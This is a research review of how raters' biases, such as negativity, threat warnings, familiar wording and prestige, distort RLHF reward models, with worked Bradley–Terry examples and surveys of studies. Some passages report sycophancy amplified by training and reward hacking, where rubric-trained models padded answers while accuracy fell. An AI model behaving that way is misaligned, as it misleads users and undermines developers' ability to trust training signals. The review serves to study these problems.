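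The inconsistencies did not cancel out. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The scale may explain part of the gap in scores, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if unreliable raters were simply more alarmed by threats, one would expect their scores to be higher.

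### Evolved or learned?

The smoke-detector argument for an evolved readiness to believe warnings can be written as an inequality. Suppose that a warning is true with probability p, that ignoring a true warning costs H, and that heeding a false one costs c. Believing the warning is the cheaper policy on average when

pH > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(c + H)

If ignoring a true warning does 99 times as much harm as heeding a false one, people should act on any warning with more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. Even if the harms were often this unequal for human ancestors, they may not be for a chatbot user. For example, an exaggerated warning about a medicine could lead someone to avoid a treatment they need.

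This argument explains why a bias would have been useful, but people could also learn the same bias. Children find out what happens when they ignore warnings, and adults live with news media that report more disasters than ordinary days. Evidence from several cultures would help separate the two explanations. Fessler and colleagues cite earlier German studies by Hilbig in which people also believed negatively framed statements more readily, but Germany and the United States are not very different in this respect. Stubbersfield reports that Russians paid more attention to negative material than Americans did, which suggests that culture at least changes the strength of the bias.

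Present incentives can also have the same effect as an evolved bias. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) uses a mathematical model and an experiment to show that people make more minor errors to avoid serious ones. A rater who loses work for missing a dangerous answer, but not for rewarding a needless warning, has good reason to favour warnings. In the model, evolved biases could distort beliefs, but beliefs often still developed in the right direction unless the bias was strong. The effects of an evolved bias on behaviour may therefore be hard to detect.

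The origin of a bias affects whether hiring different raters would reduce it. Suppose two answers are equally good and only one contains a warning. If people everywhere choose the answer with the warning 60 per cent of the time, recruiting more raters from more countries only gives a more precise estimate of 60 per cent. If half the raters choose it 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the bias cancels out. If the other half has no preference, the average is 55 per cent, so diversity reduces the bias without removing it.

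Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same distinction for the effects of working conditions. Independent errors in both directions tend to average out, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. High agreement between raters doesn't protect against a shared bias, because the bias makes them agree. Selecting raters for agreement can also make a local bias worse by excluding people who don't share it.

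An evolved bias can vary in strength from person to person, as suggested by the differences between people who see the world as dangerous and people who don't. A learned bias can be widespread, because raters in many countries may read similar news, work for the same platform and follow the same guidelines. Developers therefore need to know how much a bias varies among the people they could hire, and in which direction. They can measure this without knowing whether the bias evolved, by giving the same matched pairs to raters in several countries.

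## What would each bias do to a learned reward?

With a small addition, the Bradley–Terry formula can show how a bias among raters would change the learned reward. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for the biases known from cultural evolution, although Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a similar one for stressed raters. The figures in the following example are invented to show the mechanism.

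### A biased rater

The standard formula assumes that raters compare answers by their real value, r. Suppose that a cue, such as an alarming story, also attracts them, so that they compare answers by

r(x) + w·c(x)

Here c(x) is 1 if answer x contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the strength of the cue's pull. With β set to 1, the chance of choosing answer a over answer b becomes

P(a preferred to b) = logistic(r(a) − r(b) + w(c(a) − c(b)))

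Suppose someone asks about the side effects of a medicine. One answer is accurate, and the other is a little less accurate but opens with an alarming story about a very rare reaction. The accurate answer is better by 0.5, but the story is worth 1 to the raters. They therefore rate the second answer 0.5 higher and choose it 62 per cent of the time. Without the story, they would choose the accurate answer 62 per cent of the time.

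A reward model trained on these choices fits them best by scoring the rival 0.5 points higher, which reverses the correct ranking. In general, it learns r + w·c instead of r.

Collecting more comparisons makes this worse. With 25 comparisons of the two answers, the accurate one will win a majority by luck about one time in ten; with 100, less than one time in a hundred. No one can detect the bias from the choices alone, because people who really benefited from the alarming story would make the same ones.

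*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters' choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average value of each answer, even with unlimited data. The paper calls such influences "hidden context", and examples include who the rater was and what mood they were in.

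If both answers in a comparison contain the cue, its effect cancels out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes this point about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the user can give agreement a higher reward. Even in a very large dataset, therefore, only a few comparisons may determine how the reward model treats a particular cue.

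### Why noise is less harmful than bias

Raters also make random mistakes, and a lower β means more of them. With no cue, raters choose the accurate answer 62 per cent of the time at β = 1, 56 per cent at β = 0.5 and 51 per cent at β = 0.1. As β falls, the reward model learns a smaller difference between the answers and needs more comparisons to detect it, but it still scores the accurate answer higher.

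Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds more widely. If random errors have the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions and with enough data the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. A cue breaks that condition because it raises the ratings of some answers and not others. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of fixing β because it treats every departure from the true reward as random noise, when cognitive biases push in a particular direction. They propose changing β from one comparison to the next.

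Not all raters will respond to a cue. If only half respond to the alarming story, they choose the rival 62 per cent of the time and the others choose it 38 per cent of the time, so choices split 50–50 and the reward model scores the two answers equally. If the story is worth 3 points instead of 1, the ranking reverses once about 22 per cent of raters respond to it. Even if those who responded chose the rival every time, about 20 per cent of raters would have to respond before the ranking reversed.

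Strong preferences therefore count for less than their strength would suggest. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on raters with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. In their invented example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score answers that mention the grant lower, even though the information matters greatly to a minority and only slightly inconveniences the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. Similarly, a mild bias that most raters share could outweigh the strong objections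 of a few.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express the effect of a partly shared bias as f·δ, where f is the fraction of ratings affected and δ is the change in probability among them. If 20 per cent of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 per cent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12.

Such a small shift could be hard to detect. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may make similar judgments, in which case each additional rater provides less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of the estimated preference would then be about 7 percentage points, more than twice the shift. Nobody has measured the real correlation among raters.

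### How training strengthens the effect

Let τ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to the starting model during training. (Some papers call it β, or use β for its inverse, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) For a fixed reward model, the best possible outcome of this training has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score/τ)

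If two answers are equally good but only one contains the cue, training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(w/τ). With w = 1 and τ = 0.5, this factor is about 7.4. If the starting model gave the answer with the cue 20 per cent of the time, the trained model will give it about 65 per cent of the time. The share would be 40 per cent with a stronger penalty (τ = 1) and 97 per cent with a weaker one (τ = 0.2).

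The next table applies the formula to the medicine example, in which the answer with the alarming story is worse. It assumes that τ = 0.5 and that the starting model gives that answer 20 per cent of the time and the accurate one otherwise.

| Raters | Choose the accurate answer | Accurate answer's lead in reward | Alarming answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, β = 1 | 62% | 0.5 | 8% |
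| Unbiased but noisier, β = 0.5 | 56% | 0.25 | 13% |
| Half respond to the cue | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| All respond to the cue | 38% | −0.5 | 40% |

Noise makes training less effective at removing the worse answer. A bias that all raters share makes training promote it.

Real training only approximates this formula, and real answers differ in more than one way. Shapira and colleagues derive a more general condition. Light training makes a feature more common if the starting model's answers with that feature score higher on average than its answers without it. A real bias may therefore not make its cue more common. For example, if answers with alarming stories are usually much worse in other respects, their lower quality can outweigh the bias in favor of the story. With heavier training, the highest scores matter more than the averages, so a few answers that contain the cue and score exceptionally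 well can change the result.

The researchers tested this on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where the agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

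This is good evidence that a tilt in the reward predicts which way behaviour changes. It is weaker evidence about where the tilt comes from, because the experiment started with already trained reward models and did not measure the raters whose feedback trained them.

A preference for familiar wording would have an especially direct effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model it by adding α·log(starting probability) to the reward, where α is the strength of the preference. At the optimum, training raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/τ. Suppose a model tells the more familiar of two equally good jokes three times as often as the other. If α and τ are both 0.5, the power is 2, and after training it tells the familiar joke nine times as often. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is one reason trained chatbots keep giving similar answers to open-ended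 requests.

All these calculations assume that the reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly. But it may give a cue more weight than raters do, perhaps because the cue is easier to recognise than quality, and the trained model may then be more biased than the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and similar preference models on several superficial features of answers and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

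### Comparison with repeated copying

The simplest mathematical account of how repeated copying strengthens a weak bias appears in *Model 3*, part of an online course on simulating cultural evolution. Each person who holds variant B meets a randomly chosen member of the population. If that person holds the favoured variant, A, the first switches to it with probability s. If p is the proportion of people with A, then after one step the proportion is

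p′ = p + p(1 − p)s

This multiplies the odds of A by about 1 + s at each step. When s = 0.1, A grows from 20 to 65 per cent of the population in about 20 steps. Training produced the same change in the earlier example, with w = 1 and τ = 0.5.

The two processes have other features in common. *Chapter 3 Biased transmission*, from a similar course, shows that the speed at which a variant spreads depends on the difference between the two variants' chances of being copied. Chances of 0.6 and 0.5 produce the same pattern as 0.1 and 0. Similarly, a rater's choice depends only on the difference between scores. Change is also fastest when both variants are common. The term p(1 − p) appears both in the copying model and in Shapira and colleagues' formula for the effect of training, so if a starting model almost never mentions gossip, even a strong bias in favour of gossip will have little effect at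 first.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, distinguishes cultural selection, in which people adopt some variants more often than others, from biased transformation, in which people change variants as they pass them on. Raters select responses without changing them, so the comparison itself has no obvious counterpart to the changes people make in transmission chains, such as turning ambiguous events into bad ones.

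Copying also involves a new decision by a new person at every step, while training applies one fixed reward throughout. The bias would compound if developers trained a model, collected fresh comparisons of its answers and started the next round of training from that model. Each round with the same bias and penalty would multiply the odds by exp(w/τ) again.

Simulations of language change show that a small bias can have a large effect when learning is repeated. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which simple neural networks learned the meanings of words like "most" from the previous generation, for 300 generations of ten networks each. The meanings were random at first but came to resemble the kind that an individual network learns slightly more easily.

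### Learning from a human whose biases are unknown

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem in machines that infer what people want by watching what they do. These machines rely on an assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals, and that assumption is never completely right.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the human can, in a constructed case, make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible. But such a case requires a hypothetical person who behaves strangely in exactly the situations that the machine observes.

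Their second result excludes such cases by assuming, roughly, that raising an option's reward never makes someone turn away from it. A person who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations and in a game where ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The more closely the assumed model matched this behaviour, the more accurate the inferred reward was.

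The medicine example is also well behaved in this sense, because the error in a cue-bearing answer's score is w. However, rankings can change abruptly even when scores change gradually. The accurate answer is ahead at a pull of 0.4 but behind at 0.6. Small errors in the reward therefore matter most when the answers are close in quality.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with several known biases. When the machine assumed that a biased person's errors were random, it could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. This can also happen in the medicine example, where a coin toss would identify the better answer half the time, but a large number of biased comparisons would almost always identify the wrong one.

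A machine that modeled the bias inferred people's goals much better, often even when it modeled the right type of bias at the wrong strength. Some biases made people's goals easier to infer. In one simulation, a far-sighted driver merged into traffic in the same way whether or not they cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference.

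Both papers study sequences of actions rather than comparisons between texts. If the second finding also holds for comparisons between texts, a list of likely biases would be useful even without precise estimates of their strength. In the medicine example, a developer who knew that w was 1 could recover the correct difference of 0.5 from the biased choices. However, a developer could not infer w from the choices alone.

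### Two meanings of negativity bias

Negativity bias could affect ratings in two ways, with different consequences for a chatbot.

The first bias is a preference for negative content. Raters would find an answer more interesting or important if it described bad events, so w would be positive for a cue such as "mentions something bad". A history answer that focused on famine would outscore an equally accurate one about the harvests between famines. After training, the model would describe the world more gloomily than before.

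Second, raters would give an error, an offensive phrase or a risky suggestion more weight than an equally large merit. Horter and colleagues suggest that something like this may appear in preference data, citing prospect theory, in which losses affect people more than gains of the same size. Chan and colleagues simulate such a person, using a parameter that sets how much more negative rewards count than positive ones. When it is very large, the simulated person mainly tries to avoid anything bad.

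Suppose a bold answer has merits worth 3 points and a flaw worth 1, while a bland answer has merits worth 1.5 points and no flaws. The bold answer is better by 0.5. If raters count flaws double, its score falls to 1 and the bland answer leads by 0.5. Raters will then choose the bland answer 62 per cent of the time, and training will make the model more cautious and less willing to offend. In the earlier formula, the flaw is the cue and its pull is negative.

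The retelling experiments directly support only the first kind. They measured what happens to bad events in a story, not how people judge a flawed text. The two kinds can also occur together, so a model could avoid saying anything objectionable and still tend to talk about disasters. Their effects on tone might then partly cancel out.

Researchers cannot tell these two biases apart by checking whether raters prefer answers with warnings. A rater with a taste for negative content may like a warning because it is alarming, and a rater who weighs flaws heavily may count a missing warning as a serious fault. A better test of the first bias is to change whether the events in an answer are good or bad while keeping its quality constant. To test for the second, researchers could add a merit and a flaw that a separate group of people had judged equally large, and see whether the answer's score falls.

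### Predictions for each bias

The same approach gives a prediction for each of the other biases. For most of them, the cue is part of what the answer describes. Prestige is less straightforward because no person wrote either of the chatbot's answers, so the prestige would have to come from something in the text, such as a famous name or an expert's tone.

| Bias | Prediction for two otherwise equal answers | Other explanation to rule out |
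|---|---|---|
| Taste for negative content | The one describing worse events scores higher | The bad news is more useful to the user |
| Heavier weight on flaws | A bland answer beats one with an extra merit and an equally large flaw | Guidelines tell raters to punish flaws |
| Threat | One that mentions an unlikely danger beats one with a harmless bad detail | The warning is worth having, or makes the answer look thorough |
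| Social information | One that explains something through people and relationships beats an impersonal one | Examples with people are easier to follow |
| Stereotypes | One with a stereotypical detail beats one with an unexpected detail | The stereotypical detail fits the question better |
| Prestige | The same claim scores higher when a famous person makes it, even outside their field | The source is real evidence that the claim is true |

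The prediction for negative content has the best experimental support. The table leaves out disgust because experiments on it conflict too much to predict the direction of its effect.

Researchers can test each prediction in the raters' choices, the reward model's scores and the trained model's answers. If the bias comes from raters, the raters should prefer the cue in matched pairs, the reward model should score it higher, and the trained model should use it more often than it would after training on an unbiased reward. This increase should be larger when the penalty τ is smaller. If the reward model scores a cue higher but its raters did not prefer it, the higher scores must have another source, such as the text the underlying language model first learned from.

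## Do reward models weigh negative content more heavily than positive?

Raters with a negativity bias might favour answers about bad events, or they might punish an answer's flaws more than they reward its merits. Existing measurements give little support to the first possibility. Reward models more often score positive wording higher, and visitors to a large comparison website show almost no preference for either tone. The second possibility has better support, because serious inaccuracies lower an answer's score far more than minor ones do. But nobody has shown that raters penalise serious inaccuracies more than they deserve.

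### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how reward models score positive and negative words in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They chose ten openly available reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which was about 256,000 tokens for a Gemma model and 128,000 for a Llama model.

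One Gemma reward model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and gave many of its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. A Llama reward model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

The researchers measured sentiment with two lists of words that experts had classified, one of them on a scale from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They fitted one line to the reward scores of the positive words and another to those of the negative words. A steeper line means the reward changes more with each point of sentiment. If reward models always gave more weight to negative content, the line for negative words would be steeper for every question.

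The result depended on the question. The line was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" thing ever, and in nine for the "best" thing ever. When the researchers asked for the "worst" thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones, and on average the line was steeper among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this reversal.

These questions make some words correct and others wrong, which could explain most of the pattern. "Boring" and "murder" are both wrong answers when someone asks for the greatest thing ever, so a reward model would probably score them similarly. "Nice" and "love" are both positive, but "love" is a much better answer. When someone asks for the worst thing, "murder" becomes a good answer and "boring" a weak one. A reward model with no general bias toward either kind of content could therefore produce the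 same slopes.

To test whether reward models favor negative content, researchers would need a prompt that positive and negative answers can satisfy equally well, such as a request to name an important event of the twentieth century. They would also need answers longer than a single word, because raters rarely compare single words and the models may behave differently on the longer text they normally score.

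Christian and colleagues used an automated method to find longer answers that one of the Gemma models scored highly. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, answers that called the matter subjective scored especially well. The researchers suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where it is appropriate. They also note that the best answers to the "worst" question scored lower than the best answers to the other questions. This difference is weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt.

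### Frequent words and minority groups

More frequent words also scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so this could have been an effect of sentiment. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the advantage was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

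They compare reward models' preference for common words to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them often. But a reward model might also favour common words because it starts as a language model, which has learned to predict them. A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that the starting model influences the scores. It used 27 positively worded prompts and 27 negatively worded ones. For the positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference appeared even when developers had used the same preference data and training procedure, and the researchers also found it in the original language models. A single word's score therefore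 doesn't directly measure what raters liked.

In the 2025 study, reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" and "Jews". The study compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of over 7,000 people, objects and ideas. "Black people" came roughly 200th in the volunteers' ranking but about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

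Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content caused these low scores. If many rejected answers in a dataset are hateful and mention a minority group, while few chosen answers mention that group, the reward model can fit the data partly by lowering the score of any answer that mentions it. In the notation of the previous section, the mention becomes a cue with a negative pull, even if every rater objected only to the hatred. The researchers could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

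If the explanation is right, the reward model has extended the penalty for a real flaw to harmless content. This differs from a negativity bias in the raters, who may have judged every pair correctly.

### Tone in full-length answers

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how sentiment affects the scores reward models give longer texts. They asked a language model to rewrite a positive text as a negative one, or the reverse, and change nothing else. The model also corrected typing errors and polished the style, so they had it rewrite the result back to the original sentiment and compared the two rewrites' scores. Both rewrites had been polished, so most of the effect of the polishing should cancel out.

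This method generally gave a larger estimated effect of sentiment than a simple comparison of positive and negative texts. The paper also prints ten examples from a dataset of chatbot conversations. One reward model scored the positive rewrite higher in eight of them, lower in one and the same in one.

Some of these pairs differ in more than sentiment. In one, the positive version calls bouillabaisse a "wonderful" example of a seafood soup and the negative version calls it a "disappointing" one, which is an odd answer to a question about soup. In another, the negative version says that a degree is "unable" to do what the original said it could. A reward model could penalise such answers because they are strange or false. The examples therefore give no sign that reward models favour negative content, but they don't establish that reward models favour positive content either.

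Real users' choices suggest a much smaller effect. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 115,396 votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. They used one language model to label each answer's tone and another to score its accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much each feature contributed to a user's choice while holding the others fixed.

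Positive tone added 0.04 to an answer's score and negative tone added 0.01, on the scale where a one-point lead gives a 73 per cent chance of winning. A positive answer would therefore beat an otherwise identical neutral one about 51 per cent of the time, and a negative answer would do so about 50 per cent of the time. The estimate for negative tone is less certain because only 2 per cent of answers had a negative tone. Its standard error is compatible with a win rate from about 47 to 53 per cent.

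This narrow range rules out a strong average preference for negative tone on Arena, but not a preference for negative events, because an answer can describe a famine in a neutral tone. The retelling experiments tested the events in a story, which the Arena analysis didn't measure.

People in another dataset also slightly preferred positive answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found more joy and love in the answers people chose, and more anger in those they rejected. Highly toxic answers were also more likely to be rejected. The differences were small, and they do not show whether people disliked negative emotion or rudeness.

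### How much does a flaw cost?

The Arena votes also provide some of the best evidence on whether flaws matter more than merits. Fradkin and colleagues let the penalty for inaccuracy vary freely along the accuracy scale, requiring only that lower accuracy never make an answer more appealing. The table uses their estimates to compare three equal drops in accuracy, for a user with average tastes and otherwise identical answers.

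| Accuracy scores compared | Difference in value to the user | More accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 7 against 4 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 4 against 1 | 2.14 | 89% |

For an answer that scores 4, a three-point drop hurts about four and a half times as much as a three-point rise helps. One would expect this if users punished serious flaws heavily. Arena's visitors are volunteers who write their own prompts, so guidelines for paid raters cannot explain the result.

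Small flaws have surprisingly little effect. An answer with an accuracy of 7 would narrowly beat one with an accuracy of 10 that is one standard deviation shorter, because the extra length adds 0.39, slightly more than the lower accuracy takes away. If users gave extra weight to every flaw, even a modest loss of accuracy would probably matter more than this.

The steep penalty for low scores may also be justified. A three-point difference on an AI judge's scale need not represent the same difference in accuracy everywhere on the scale, and Fradkin and colleagues do not assume that it does. A drop from 4 to 1 could mean going from a partly useful answer to a dangerous one. To show a bias, researchers would have to measure how much each error harms the user, and then show that choices penalize errors more than that harm warrants.

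People who judge scientific papers seem to treat good and bad points more evenly. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled how reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, combine scores from 1 to 4 on separate criteria into an overall judgment. Human reviewers' overall judgments rose roughly linearly as the score on one criterion increased and the others stayed fixed. A drop from 3 to 2 therefore lowered the overall judgment about as much as a rise from 3 to 4 raised it. Reviewers have formal criteria and more time than a chatbot user, which may make them less sensitive to a single bad feature.

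How much a flaw lowers a rating can also depend on how researchers measure the flaw. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 8,000 English conversations in which people from many countries rated answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Software estimated the probability that each answer was toxic and the probability that it showed reasoning and nuance. The researchers' coefficients imply that scores were about 13 per cent higher when the estimated probability of reasoning and nuance was 10 percentage points higher, and about 6 per cent lower when the estimated probability of toxicity was 10 points higher.

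The two probabilities are not in matching units, so they don't establish that a merit counts for twice as much as a flaw. More toxic answers had lower average ratings but were somewhat more likely to receive the highest rating in a set, mainly in conversations about controversial topics. Perhaps a blunt answer on a divisive subject strongly pleases some people and offends others. A reward model that learned only from the winning answers could then give toxicity a higher score than the average ratings justify.

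### Asking which answer is better

Christian and colleagues argue that the usual question of which response is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. They cite an experiment in which people considered two holidays, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and the other with few of either. People tended to pick the first both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. They seem to pay more attention to merits when choosing and to flaws when rejecting.

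If raters only choose answers and never reject them, their choices may contain more information about merits than about flaws. The reward model would then learn to distinguish good answers from excellent ones better than bad answers from terrible ones. This could be a problem when developers want to steer a model away from harmful output.

The rankings from EloEverything fit the argument. The researchers measured agreement between models and volunteers with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.19 among the volunteers' hundred highest-ranked items and 0.08 among their hundred lowest. The volunteers ranked the Holocaust last, for example, while most of the models ranked it considerably higher. But both correlations are low, and the volunteers were also answering a positively framed question.

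*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly against asking which answer is better, because "better" combines accuracy, tone, safety and many other qualities whose importance changes with the situation. It proposes relying more on constraints that specify what a model should avoid. Like the argument about framing, this is a reason to run an experiment, but it isn't experimental evidence.

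The Bradley–Terry formula cannot produce the imbalance by itself. It treats "a is better than b" and "b is worse than a" as the same fact, so asking which answer is worse instead of which is better matters only if it changes people's choices. The votes on Arena suggest that people can be very sensitive to differences among bad answers when they choose the better one. Arena also lets users reject both answers, which they did in 15 per cent of votes, so its question is less one-sided than simply asking which answer is better.

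A reward model can become insensitive to differences between bad answers for a simpler reason. If most comparisons pair a bad answer with a good one, they provide little information about which of two bad answers is worse. A developer could test this by adding comparisons between bad answers while keeping the question the same.

Evidence from other kinds of reward also casts doubt on the idea that rewards are generally less accurate for low-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared rubric-based scores with a reference model's preferences. With the initial rubrics, the scores predicted those preferences 66 per cent of the time among low-scoring answers but only 40 per cent among high-scoring ones. Better rubrics narrowed the gap but did not close it. These rewards came from written criteria, so the result may not apply to reward models trained on human comparisons.

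*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that leading reward models separate good responses from bad ones well but often give different scores to equally good responses. The wider spread of scores among positive words could partly reflect such unnecessary distinctions rather than better judgment.

Insensitivity to differences among bad answers may also matter less than it seems. Suppose two answers score 5 and 8 points below the best one, and the penalty τ from the previous section is 0.5. Training makes the first about 22,000 times less likely relative to the best answer, and the second almost 9 million times less likely, so both nearly disappear. The difference matters more when every answer the model is likely to give is bad.

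### Human teachers and the form of feedback

In older machine learning experiments, people who watched a program or robot learn a task and gave it feedback tended to reward its actions more than they punished them. Thomaz and Breazeal found this pattern, and Knox and Stone later confirmed it, according to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), cites several other studies with the same result.

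*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports that in an experiment with the game Tetris, 17 per cent of participants kept giving a learner positive feedback even though it played terribly. Too much praise can stop a program from finishing its task. For example, if a teacher rewards a robot for every step towards a door, the robot may learn that walking in circles earns more reward than reaching the door.

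*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog by moving a slider after each action. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well. It then behaved the same way in every case, and people tended to give positive feedback if it had behaved badly before and negative feedback otherwise. The positive feedback may have been praise for improvement or encouragement for the learner.

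This generosity should mostly disappear when raters compare two answers. A rater who would add ten points to both leaves the difference between them unchanged and still has to choose one. The findings about teachers are therefore poor evidence against flaws weighing more heavily than strengths in ordinary preference data. They are more relevant when developers train on individual scores or thumbs-up ratings.

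Other forms of feedback build an imbalance into the reward. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, describes a standard method for evaluating translations in which professionals mark each error and its severity. Elegant phrasing adds no points, so a translation can only lose them. This favours cautious work even if the evaluators have no negativity bias.

Rubrics can have the opposite effect, rewarding what an answer contains while leaving some important faults unpunished. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. Even with a strong AI grader, much of the improvement came from including more of the required content, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model,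 but judges without them preferred the original.

### Which kind of negativity bias remains plausible?

A general preference for negative content now seems unlikely to influence reward models strongly. Any such preference would have to be specific to bad events and barely extend to an answer's tone. It remains plausible that serious errors get extra weight, but the Arena votes suggest that minor errors do not.

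No published experiment appears to have run the matched tests proposed in the previous section and then trained a reward model on the raters' choices.

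## Do raters reward signs of prestige and authority?

People often decide what to believe or copy based on who it comes from. Raters can rarely do this, because the answers they compare come from unnamed AI models. But a confident tone, technical vocabulary or a list of references can make an answer seem as if an expert wrote it. The best evidence is about confidence. Crowdworkers overlook more mistakes in assertive answers, and recent reward models penalise correct answers that express doubt. It is harder to show that prestige bias causes these effects.

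### Why people defer to the skilled

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains prestige as a product of how people learn skills from one another. A young hunter would like to copy the best hunter in the camp, but luck decides much of each day's catch, so it's hard to tell who that is. The learner also needs to spend time near the expert, and so offers respect, help and favours in exchange for access. Newcomers can then copy the person everyone else defers to, without having to judge skill for themselves.

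Dominance also brings deference, but by force or threat. People give way to a bully to avoid getting hurt, while they defer to an admired healer because they want the healer's knowledge. Dominance exists in other primates. According to *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review by Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), Henrich and Gil-White believe that prestige is probably unique to humans because it depends on copying others accurately.

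The theory also predicts that prestigious people will have influence outside their own field. A learner can't easily tell whether a hunter succeeds because of his bow, his aim, his sleep or his magic charm, so the learner may do better by copying all of them. In an experiment that the review describes, three- and four-year-olds watched two adults, only one of whom was getting attention from bystanders. The children adopted that adult's preferences, but only for the kind of thing (food or artefacts) they had seen the adult express preferences about. This supports prestige bias but not its spread to other fields.

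### Mixed results in experiments

If prestige is a useful shortcut, prestigious people should usually be skilled. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a better reputation as hunters did better on three of four tests, including archery. In a study of the Tsimane in Bolivia, men whom others named as important for their personal qualities did not know significantly more about medicinal plants. However, most nominations went to men in formal positions, so the study may have measured power more than prestige.

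In one laboratory game, adults designed virtual arrowheads and could copy each other's designs. They were more likely to copy arrowheads that other players had looked at for a long time. When the game later showed players' scores too, people used attention and scores about equally, even though attention was unrelated to success. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes an online quiz in which people could answer a question themselves or copy another player. *Formalising prestige bias* reports that players considered how often others had copied someone when choosing whom to copy.

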